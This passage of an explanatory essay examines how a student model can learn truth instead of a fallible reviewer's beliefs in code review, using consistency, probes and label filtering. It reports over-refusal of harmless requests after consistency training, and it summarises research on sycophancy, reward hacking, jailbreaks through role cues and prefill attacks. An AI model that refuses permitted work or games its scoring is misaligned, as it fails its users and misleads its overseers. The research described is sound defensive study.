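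A student that has to give both versions the same answer contradicts exactly one label in each of the 90 pairs, whichever answer it gives. So h loses its advantage on these pairs, but the truth doesn't gain one, and the choice depends on which answer is easier for the student to learn. In another 20 pairs, the bug fools the reviewer with or without the comments, so both labels are wrong and a consistent student fits them best by giving the wrong answer for both versions. Such a student could be following a slightly different concept, "what the reviewer would believe without the comments", which is perfectly consistent under this edit.

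Extra versions of each program could break the ties, but only if people label most of them correctly. If nine versions keep the comment and one lacks it, the majority label is wrong. To choose a better mix, the company needs some idea of which versions people judge more reliably.

The evidence for this approach is mostly theoretical. In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues tried a paraphrase penalty without success, but they don't mention choosing rephrasings that would change the supervisor's answer. A better test would use edits that provably preserve what a program does, focus on those that change the supervisor's verdict, and separately report the student's accuracy on programs that the supervisor gets wrong both before and after the edit.

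### Reliable answers where the concepts differ

The most direct evidence is a correct label for an input on which y and h differ. Suppose they differ on 15% of inputs and an expert correctly labels 20 inputs chosen at random. On average, y and h will differ on three of the 20, and the probability that they differ on at least one is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%.

The number of labels required grows quickly as the two concepts become more alike.

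| Share of inputs on which y and h differ | Chance that 20 random labels include one | Random labels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 96% | 19 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Collecting even 3,000 labels is feasible for many tasks. The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the labeled cases are chosen at random. If experts can only give reliable answers for programs that people judge well, even a large set of labels may include no decisive case. For instance, experts might be able to verify any program of up to 100 lines, while misleading comments only fool people in longer ones. Ten thousand verified short programs would then fit y and h equally well.

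The company would have to hope that a student trained on easy cases generalises in the intended way. In one test, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, with difficulty rated by how well people do on each puzzle. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models often did well after training only on examples that small models get right, though harder training examples generally gave better results.

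Canavan and colleagues ran a test closer to code review. They again trained a linear probe on comparisons of two numbers, but used it to rank sequences of computer commands by whether they were safe or malicious. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the commands in its training data were safe, a realistic proportion. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached only 0.67. It also followed features other than truth in the tests described earlier, so labels from easy tasks seem useful but unreliable.

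Another option is to create decisive cases on purpose. A programmer can plant a subtle bug in a working program, add a comment that hides it, and label the result "incorrect" with complete confidence. This gives correct labels where the reviewer goes wrong. But programmers can only plant the kinds of bug they can think of. A student might still learn what a reviewer who knew all these tricks would believe, as Christiano and colleagues feared in the case of the vault.

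Reliable labels needn't be perfect. If an expert makes random mistakes on 5% of programs, a single decisive label that agrees with y still favours y over h by 19 to 1. But the expert's mistakes have to be independent of the reviewer's, because an expert who falls for the same comments would confirm h every time.

### Training several students that disagree

Random sampling wastes expert time on programs where y and h agree. The company could look for programs where they differ by training several students that all fit the labels and checking where the students give different answers.

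*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for this. One of its motivating examples is a set of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of the images show a thin tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The labels are correct, but they fit both the collapsed lung and the tube, so a model trained on them can learn to look for the tube. This makes it less accurate on patients who haven't been treated yet.

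The method uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer:

1. It trains every head to fit the labelled examples.
2. On a separate set of unlabelled examples, it penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads, a measure of how well one head's answers predict the other's. An optional extra term stops a head from giving the same answer to everything.
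3. It finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

If the penalty in the second step only rewarded disagreement, it could produce one head and its exact opposite, and both would rely on the same feature of the input.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background usually matches the bird. Accuracy on the worst group of photographs, such as water birds on land, rose by more than 15%. In harder tests, where the misleading feature matched the label in every training example, the method did better with four labels from the new data than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

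The code-review problem is less suitable for this method because each head has to fit the labels. In the example with 1,000 questions, a head that reports y contradicts 22% of the labels, while a head that reports h contradicts 10%. The first step, fitting the heads to the labels, therefore favors the reviewer's belief over the truth whenever the labels contain the reviewer's systematic errors. This step works much better with reliable labels from easy programs. The concepts y and h fit those labels equally well, so the labels can't settle the choice between them, but they can help produce both candidates.

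Another problem is that the mutual information penalty is lowest when the heads' answers are statistically independent. For evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, that means the heads agree half the time. In the example, y and h agree on 85% of inputs, so the penalty would push the heads to agree less often than they should. The company would need unlabelled programs on which comments fool the reviewer about half the time, and finding them requires some knowledge of what fools people.

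Even if the method produces one head for y and one for h, someone still has to choose between them. The heads disagree on the programs with misleading comments, so if the company asks the reviewer to label those programs, it will pick h. The method is still valuable because it shows which programs an expert should examine. Spending a week on a single program is reasonable if the result determines which of two students to use.

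Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose between heads without new labels. For images, visualisation tools can highlight the region each head relies on, so a person may be able to see that one uses the lung and the other uses the tube. The same method might show that one student relies on comments and another on code. People would then judge the reason for an answer instead of the answer itself, which may be easier. But a student that reports the truth also has to read the program's description, so relying on comments isn't proof of a mistake.

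More recently, Canavan and colleagues combined many probes on the same model instead of choosing one. In one version, they added probes to a vote one at a time, reversing a new probe's answers if it disagreed with the existing majority on more than half the examples. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually accurate, only votes among probes obtained with PCA gave answers that matched accuracy better than political leaning. Neither version was reliable across all the tests. A majority vote also helps little when most of the available features follow what people believe.

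### Listing the features that resemble truth

Instead of training several students, one could look for several concepts inside a single model. Collin Burns, who led the work on both CCS and weak-to-strong generalisation, sketched such a proposal in 2022. It rests on four hypotheses:

1. A language model consistently represents only a few features that behave like truth. To predict text, it may help to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would think so.
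2. A search similar to CCS can find all of these features, for example by finding one, then looking for another that satisfies the same logical constraints but isn't correlated with the first.
3. One of the features is whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
4. A little extra information is enough to pick this feature out. Three yes-or-no facts can single out one of eight features, and ten can single out one of 1,024.

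Burns suggested separating truth from human belief by using questions beyond human ability. The feature for human belief should give a probability close to one half on these questions, because people don't know the answers. The feature for truth should give a probability close to zero or one if the model encodes the answer. Researchers can run this test without knowing the answers, as long as they know that people don't have them.

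One objection is that deceived people are confident too. The reviewer who trusts a false comment has no doubts about the program, so both features give confident answers on it. Burns responds that the researchers choose the questions, so they can avoid deceptive cases and use questions on which people have no opinion. Once they have identified the truth feature on those questions, they can apply it to the deceptive programs.

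This is a good response, but it works only if the same feature tracks the truth on both kinds of question. The model must also have learned the answers to some questions that people can't answer, or the truth feature will be uncertain as well. Other features may also be confident, such as one that represents what a deceptive AI system would say. Burns suggested that a model simulating such a system would have to represent when that system is lying, which might expose the deception, but this is speculative.

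An experiment by Canavan and colleagues suggests that confidence may be a poor signal in practice. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political statements that express values and so have no factual answer. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political statements. Some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But the solutions always accounted for less than 60% of the variance in the scores, where 50% would mean that the scores were equally spread out on both kinds of statement. The methods were therefore about as confident on the political statements as on the solutions. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and value judgements differ from factual questions that are too hard for people. Still, a test that looks for probabilities near one half works only if the methods produce such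 probabilities when they should.

The search for uncorrelated features has the same problem as the heads. If y and h agree on 85% of a balanced set of questions, their correlation is 0.7, and if they agree on 99%, it is 0.98. A search that found the reviewer's belief first and then excluded everything correlated with it would exclude the truth. Questions on which people have no opinion may help here too, since the two features should be less correlated on them.

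The truth may also be missing from the list. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* showed, with its poems about the sun, that a search without labels can't find a concept that the model doesn't readily use. One argument that models do use truth is that, when a text contains a series of hard questions with correct answers, a model that can tell true answers from false ones will predict the next answer better. But the model could represent this information in a complicated form, and then a simple probe might find the reviewer's belief more easily. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list would be short. The proposal is attractive because it could work where no person can check anything, but each of its hypotheses is still unresolved.

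### Letting the student discount labels

The remaining methods keep the supervisor's labels but allow the student to ignore some of them. One is the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used, whose training target for an input x is

(1 − w) × ỹ(x) + w × f̂(x)

where ỹ(x) is the supervisor's probability for "yes", and f̂(x) is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 or 0. The weight w starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. To round the answers, the method counts the half of each batch with the highest outputs as "yes" and the rest as "no".

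Suppose the supervisor gives a buggy program a 90% probability of being correct, and a large student leans towards "no". At the start, the target is 0.9, so training pulls the student towards the supervisor's mistake. If the student still leans towards "no" when w, the weight on its own answer, passes 0.44, about 12% of the way through training, the target drops below one half. If it still does at w = 0.75, the target is 0.225 and the student can keep its answer. If it already leans towards "yes" by then, the target is 0.975 and the loss strengthens the mistake.

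The confidence loss can therefore remove any supervisor error that the student still tends to reject after this early period, whether the error is occasional or consistent. It can't remove an error that the student learns as readily as the truth. It improved results on the language tasks and reduced how much students picked up their supervisors' errors later in training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 percentage points with the confidence loss, compared with about 15 under ordinary training. The gains from the confidence loss largely disappeared when every input stated the supervisor's answer.

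The rounding step also assumes that half of the answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, and for unbalanced ones they suggest estimating the share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions. A reviewer who approves too many programs would then pass that tendency on to the student.

Trust functions work before training, by removing labels that are probably wrong. A simple version of this idea keeps only the labels about which the supervisor is most confident. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but no longer helped at 70 to 80%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the supervisor's internal activations instead:

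1. They run the supervisor on a dataset with known answers and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. They train a small network to predict these marks from the supervisor's activations at the last word of its output.
3. They apply the network to the supervisor's answers on a new dataset without known answers, and train the student only on those with the highest scores.

In one test, they trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five other sets. The supervisor answered only about 53% of the test questions correctly, but 98% of the labels that the network kept were right. On difficult competition mathematics, only 69% of the kept labels were right. With a supervisor from a different family of models, filtering raised the accuracy of a student with 13 billion parameters from 74.7% to 80.9%. Training on true answers gave 81.2%.

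These are strong results for model supervisors. The network became less accurate when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so what it learns is partly specific to the task. It can catch errors that show up in the activations if similar errors occurred in the dataset with known answers. A human reviewer has no activations to read, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. One could train a similar network on features of the programs, but it would have to learn from cases where somebody knew the reviewer was wrong.

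Filtering may also fail to separate y from h. In the example with 1,000 questions, a perfect filter would keep the 780 correct labels. The student that reports y fits all of these and the student that reports h fits 765, so the labels would favour y. But the reviewer got the other 15 right only by a slip. A filter that discarded every question with a misleading comment would remove those 15 too, and both students would fit the remaining labels perfectly. This could realistically happen, because in chess the network selected easier puzzles than random selection did. The filtered data could then resemble the verified short programs, where the labels are accurate but y and h always agree.

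To limit the share of wrong labels that remain, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small sample from the new dataset against true answers. If n checked labels pass the filter and a share r of them is wrong, the true share is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for a threshold fixed in advance. To show with 95% probability that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, one needs at least 150 checked labels that pass the filter, even if every one of them is right. In their demonstration, with the same 10% limit, the procedure kept 16.1% of the labels. The guarantee depends on true answers from the task itself, which the company lacks if nobody can check its programs.

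### When nobody can check the answer

The approaches differ most in what they still offer once the task exceeds what people can verify.

| Approach | What it requires | Errors it can remove | Available when nobody can check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified pairs | Edits that preserve the true answer but can change the supervisor's belief | Those that an edit exposes, once something shows which label is right | Often for code, less often elsewhere |
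| Reliable labels | Correct answers where y and h differ | Those similar to the labelled cases | Only for cases that people construct, such as planted bugs |
| Students that disagree | Labels that fit both concepts, and unlabelled inputs on which the concepts differ | None until someone chooses a student | The students are, but a reliable choice may not be |
| List of features | A short list that includes truth, and questions that the model can answer and people can't | In principle, all of them | Yes, if the hypotheses hold |
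| Confidence loss | A student that leans towards the truth early in training | Those that the student leans against | Yes, but nobody can confirm that it worked |
| Trust functions | True labels on a similar task, and the supervisor's activations | Those similar to known errors | Yes for a model supervisor, if the errors are similar enough |

A company could combine several of these by training a varied set of students on verified easy programs, then testing each student on the same programs with and without comments. If a student changes its answer in 90 of 1,000 pairs, it has made at least 90 mistakes, and the company can rule it out in favour of one that never changes its answer. Experts can then focus on programs where the remaining students disagree.

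Canavan and colleagues tried a simpler combination, training a probe on both the CCS loss and the easy number comparisons, but it only sometimes did better than other methods. The fuller combination would fail on a bug that fools the experts and that no safe edit exposes, because a student that reports the truth and one that reports what the experts believe would pass the same tests. Of these approaches, only the list of features is meant for that case, and it has the least evidence supporting it.

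## What a robustness guarantee can and cannot certify

Suppose the company has trained its student and wants to tell customers how far they can rely on it. It knows how often edits to a program change the student's answer and how often the student disagrees with the reviewer. It might make any of three claims:

- Stability: the student gives a program and its neighbours the same answer.
- Accuracy: the student is wrong on at most a certain share of programs.
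- Truthfulness: the student reports whether a program is correct, even where the reviewer would believe something else.

### From stability to accuracy to truthfulness

Stability depends only on the student and the choice of neighbours. If the company fixes a finite list of edits, it can determine whether the student is stable on a given program by trying every edit, even if no one knows whether the program works.

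Accuracy requires premises about the data and the reviewer. In the lemma of Wei and colleagues, these are that each true class expands and that the reviewer mislabels less than a third of it. With an expansion factor of 5, the lemma becomes

Err(f) ≤ 1.5 × D(f) + 2.5 × R(f) − α

Suppose the student disagrees with 13% of the labels, for 1% of programs some edit changes its answer, and the reviewer is wrong on 12% of each class. The student's error rate is then at most 19.5% + 2.5% − 12%, or 10%. The company must not overestimate the reviewer's error rate, α, because that would make the bound too low. If the reviewer were wrong on only 10% of each class, more of the student's disagreements would have to be mistakes, and the bound would rise to 12%.

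An error rate of at most 10% does not determine which programs the student gets wrong. For yes-or-no answers, the student's error is D(f) + α minus twice the share of inputs whose wrong label it overturns. That share must therefore be at least 7.5%, and the student may repeat the reviewer's mistakes on up to 4.5% of programs. In the first code reviewer example, misleading comments caused mistakes on 8% of programs, so the student could repeat more than half of these and still meet the bound. If customers later submit programs written to get past review, and half of them contain such comments, the student could be wrong on more than a quarter of all submissions.

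Applying a theorem from Lang and colleagues to the programs with misleading comments alone would not close this gap. The theorem allows any division of the inputs into groups that each have a single true answer, so the buggy programs with comments that fool the reviewer could form their own group. But it also requires fewer than half of the labels in a group to be wrong, and nearly all of the labels in this group are wrong.

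To conclude from the student's accuracy that it is truthful, the company must also know that the student's remaining mistakes don't follow the reviewer's belief. Neither the consistency test nor the labels can establish this, so the company needs other evidence, such as reliable answers on programs where the truth and the reviewer's belief differ.

### Testing expansion takes true answers

The step from stability to accuracy is hard to verify too, because it depends on expansion. To test expansion on film reviews, Lang and colleagues needed the true answers to sort the sampled inputs into correctly and wrongly labelled ones, to find neighbours with the same true answer, and to identify the inputs each trained student gets right.

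Even with true answers, the result is only an estimate of expansion. The few students trained may have missed the set that expands least, so expansion could be weaker than it looks. It could also be stronger, because the test considers only one generated neighbour for each wrongly labelled input and may miss others.

Lang and colleagues prove that an estimate from a finite sample is unlikely to exceed the true value by much, with a margin that shrinks as the number of wrongly labelled examples grows. But this result assumes that they have found the worst set in the sample, which they could only approximate. They say the test is meant to gather evidence that their assumptions hold in the real world.

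A more basic problem with using the test for certification is that a company with enough true answers to run it could use them to grade the student directly. By the inequality used earlier for filtered labels, about 600 randomly chosen programs with known answers are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the student's error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the rate in the sample. The reviewer would have mislabelled only about 72 of those programs, which is a small sample for measuring expansion. The test is more useful for explaining why a student improved, or for deciding whether to expect the same improvement on a similar task.

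The company might instead use the reviewer's careful judgement in place of the truth. In the example with 1,000 questions, this judgement is h, so the only labels that look wrong are the 100 slips. Each slip has nine neighbours whose labels look right. If every trained student learns h, the measured expansion is 1, the apparent label error is 10%, and the students disagree with 10% of the labels. The tighter version of the theorem then bounds the students' error at zero, even though they are wrong on 15% of questions.

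### What the company can measure without them

Several quantities can be computed without knowing the true answers. In the table, "edits" refers only to edits that the company knows leave the true answer unchanged, and "settled verdict" means the reviewer's most common verdict over several readings.

| Measurement | If the rate is high | If the rate is low |
|---|---|---|
| How often edits change the student's answer | The student makes many mistakes | Most of the student's mistakes, however many there are, survive the edits |
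| How often the student disagrees with new labels | The student departs from the labels, rightly or wrongly | The student's error rate is close to the reviewer's, whatever that is |
| How often the reviewer's verdict changes on a second reading | The reviewer makes many slips | Most of the reviewer's mistakes, if there are any, are settled ones |
| How often edits change the reviewer's settled verdict | The reviewer's belief is wrong on many versions | The belief has few mistakes, or the data doesn't expand enough for the older theorem |
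| How often the student departs from the settled verdict | The student has learned something other than h | The student has learned h or something close to it |

The company can estimate the last rate without asking for settled verdicts. Suppose slips flip a share s of the labels at random, and the student differs from h on a share d of inputs. On labels that played no part in training, the student's disagreement is

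D(f) = s + (1 − 2s) × d

To find s, the probability that a verdict differs from the reviewer's belief, the reviewer can judge the same programs twice. Two independent readings differ with probability 2s(1 − s), so if they differ on 18% of programs, s is 10%. A student that disagrees with 22% of new labels then differs from the reviewer's belief on 15% of inputs, while one that disagrees with 10% matches that belief on every input.

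This measurement is useful because it can show that a student has merely removed the reviewer's slips. But a student can also depart from h by making new mistakes, and d would be the same. All these rates would stay the same if h were the truth, as explained in the section on why consistency doesn't pick out the intended concept, so no combination of them can establish truthfulness.

### Consistency where the truth changes

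Besides failing to overturn a wrong label, a consistent student can go wrong by keeping its answer when an edit changes the correct answer. If someone replaces "less than" with "at most" in a working program, the program may read past the end of a list. A student that ignores such a small change will give the broken program the same label as the working one.

Researchers studied this failure in image classifiers before anyone studied it in language models. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier that gives every input the same answer. No perturbation can change its output, so by the usual definition it is perfectly robust. A less extreme classifier turns every pixel black or white before classifying a handwritten digit. This makes it robust to small changes in brightness, but it also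 erases faint strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested handwritten-digit classifiers that other researchers had made robust. For 87% of the test images, one of these classifiers gave the right answer and came with a mathematical proof that the answer would stay the same if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

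They looked for changes within this limit that would make people see a different digit. An automated method found a training image of another digit that resembled a test image, then shifted the test image's pixel values towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified samples of the images. At least 70% of those who saw an image agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

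The certified classifier still gave the automated images their original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but it concerned the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the altered images.

Robustness seems to have made this problem worse. In another test, the method changed only a few pixels. On images where people had changed their answer, an ordinary network agreed with their new answer 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a network designed to resist such changes. Among networks trained in the same way, those trained to withstand larger changes did worse on these images.

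Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem, because real collections of digits contain hardly any images halfway between a 3 and a 5. A company's test programs may also miss it, if few of them differ from a working program by a single symbol.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove a limit on the obvious remedy, a better measure of similarity. If a measure always placed inputs with the same true answer closer together than inputs with different answers, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the task. This doesn't rule out using edits that provably preserve what a program does, since they only need to produce some pairs of inputs with the same answer.

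But the company does have to choose how wide the neighbourhoods should be, and the theorem of Wei and colleagues shows that widening them can weaken the guarantee, even when it increases expansion. With an expansion factor of 5 and edits that change the truth on 0.5% of programs, the bound for the code reviewer was 7.25%. If larger edits raised the factor to 8 but changed the truth on 2% of programs, the bound would rise to 2/7 × 12% + 16/7 × 2%, or 8%.

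One can also train a classifier on the altered images with their new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that there is a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness and that some mixtures of training examples work better than others. This method can be used only when someone can supply the true label for each altered image.

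Language models can ignore important changes even without being trained for consistency. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 programming problems and changed single words that alter the task, such as "max" to "min". In 46% of cases, the resulting program still passed the tests for the original problem. When the researchers instead deleted words step by step, 85% of the programs still passed, probably because a descriptive function name was enough for the models to recognise a familiar problem. This is a small preprint, and its measure is rough because a program that fails the original tests counts as having adapted, although it may simply be wrong.

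A fair test of robustness therefore needs both kinds of edit. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) builds 4,473 tests from 100 school mathematics problems. Some tests reword a problem, and the model should give the same answer. Others make the problem impossible to answer, and the model should refuse or point this out. The stronger models among the four tested handled rewording well, but all four did worse under some kinds of change.

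### Consistency training on language models

Developers can now train models for stability directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "clean" prompt and adds a cue that should not change the response, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. In a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse, the cue might be an invented role for the model to play.

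The researchers compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), introduced earlier by Chua and colleagues, records the model's own reply to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give that reply when the cue is present. Activation consistency training (ACT) moves the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue closer to those on the clean prompt. The researchers trained separately against sycophancy and jailbreaks, and the table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent.

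| | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Correct on the same kind of question without a suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Complies with harmful requests in jailbreaks | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

The gain on sycophancy was small here but larger for some open models. BCT raised the share of wrong suggestions that Gemma 3 27B resisted from 67.8% to 79.5%. The reduction in jailbreaks is impressive, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests in one test. This looks like excessive invariance, since the model keeps refusing when the request has become harmless. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this over-refusal to how they selected the final model, and expect adding examples of harmless requests to fix it.

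"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" argues that developers should treat some alignment problems as failures of consistency, and that bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) could simplify training because nobody has to write new model answers when the guidelines change. This makes sense for prompts that state the user's opinion. The opinion doesn't change the right answer to a factual question, so the model should give the same answer with or without it. The unintended rule "agree with the user" gives different answers to the two prompts, so training on such pairs can remove that rule.

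Consistency training can't correct an answer that was already wrong on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on clean prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they trained only on prompts that the model refused without the cue. For the code reviewer, the same method could stop a student from repeating a verdict stated in the prompt. It would not reduce the effect of misleading comments unless the company treated comments as cues to ignore.

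In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in known ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. ACT lowered the rate of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by an average of 55 percentage points, and BCT lowered it by 49. Both also reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, by about 17 points.

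Sycophancy increased instead, in models that had learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed to an arithmetic problem. ACT raised the sycophancy rate by 19 points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. BCT raised it by 10 points, but the direction varied too much between runs to rule out chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the fact that their own models were already sycophantic, so the replies to clean prompts that served as training targets were often sycophantic too.

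They suggest that consistency training removes misbehaviour that is unstable and strengthens misbehaviour that is stable. This fits the argument that a consistency penalty can't remove h if rewording never changes it. The evidence is indirect, however, because they measured stability by comparing the outputs of a small and a large model on the same prompts, not by testing one model on different wordings. They found about ten times as much variation for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

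Consistency may also explain less of the improvements than it seems to. Fine-tuning models on their own ordinary outputs, without selecting for consistency, still reduced reward hacking by 7 points and hardly changed sycophancy. The five methods that generate new training labels had an average effect on sycophancy close to zero in models already trained to follow instructions.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies BCT to four more problems in well-behaved models and reports that it greatly reduced all of them. One was the prefill attack, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". After BCT, these openings no longer made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Another was replies that resemble distress after repeated rejection. BCT nearly eliminated these replies, but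 three methods that work on internal activations made them more common.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that consistency training could unify defences against many failures. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency. It likewise describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, but acknowledges the finding that such training can amplify sycophancy. All this work improves stability, but it improves accuracy or truthfulness only where the behaviour that the training spreads was already right.

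### What stability is worth

Even so, stability is valuable on its own. Suppose a student usually rejects a buggy program, but each renaming of its variables has an independent 5% chance of getting it approved. Someone who tries 20 renamings has a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. If the student's verdict never changed under renaming, these extra attempts would make no difference. Stability under rewording also means that a customer who writes "remove" gets the same verdict as one who writes "delete".

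Consistency also lets experts check more answers in the same time. If the student gives the same answer for all ten versions of a program, and the versions share a true answer, an expert can judge one version and know whether the student is right about all ten. With an erratic student, experts could still reuse their verdicts across versions, but the company would have to run the student on every version to find its mistakes.

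The theorems are also useful because they replace a vague hope that the student will avoid repeating the reviewer's mistakes with a condition that people can dispute. An engineer who knows that most misleading comments survive the permitted edits can object that expansion probably fails. It is harder to raise such an objection when the company reports only that similar students have done well on benchmarks.

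### A claim the company could defend

If experts can check a random sample of programs, the company should report the student's error rate on that sample and doesn't need the theorem. If nobody can check enough of them, it could use the figures from the start of this section and say:

> We tested the student on a large random sample of the programs that customers submit. On 99% of them, none of the edits on our published list changed its answer. It disagreed with our reviewer on 13%. Suppose the reviewer is wrong on 12% of correct programs and 12% of incorrect ones. Suppose also that, under these edits, every group of up to 12% of the correct programs has at least five times as many correct programs in its neighbourhood, and likewise for incorrect programs. Then the student is wrong on at most about 10% of customers' programs. We have not verified either assumption. Even if both hold, the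 student may repeat the reviewer's mistakes on up to about 4.5% of programs, including programs whose comments mislead the reviewer. We do not claim that it reports the truth about those programs, or that these figures apply to programs written to get past review.
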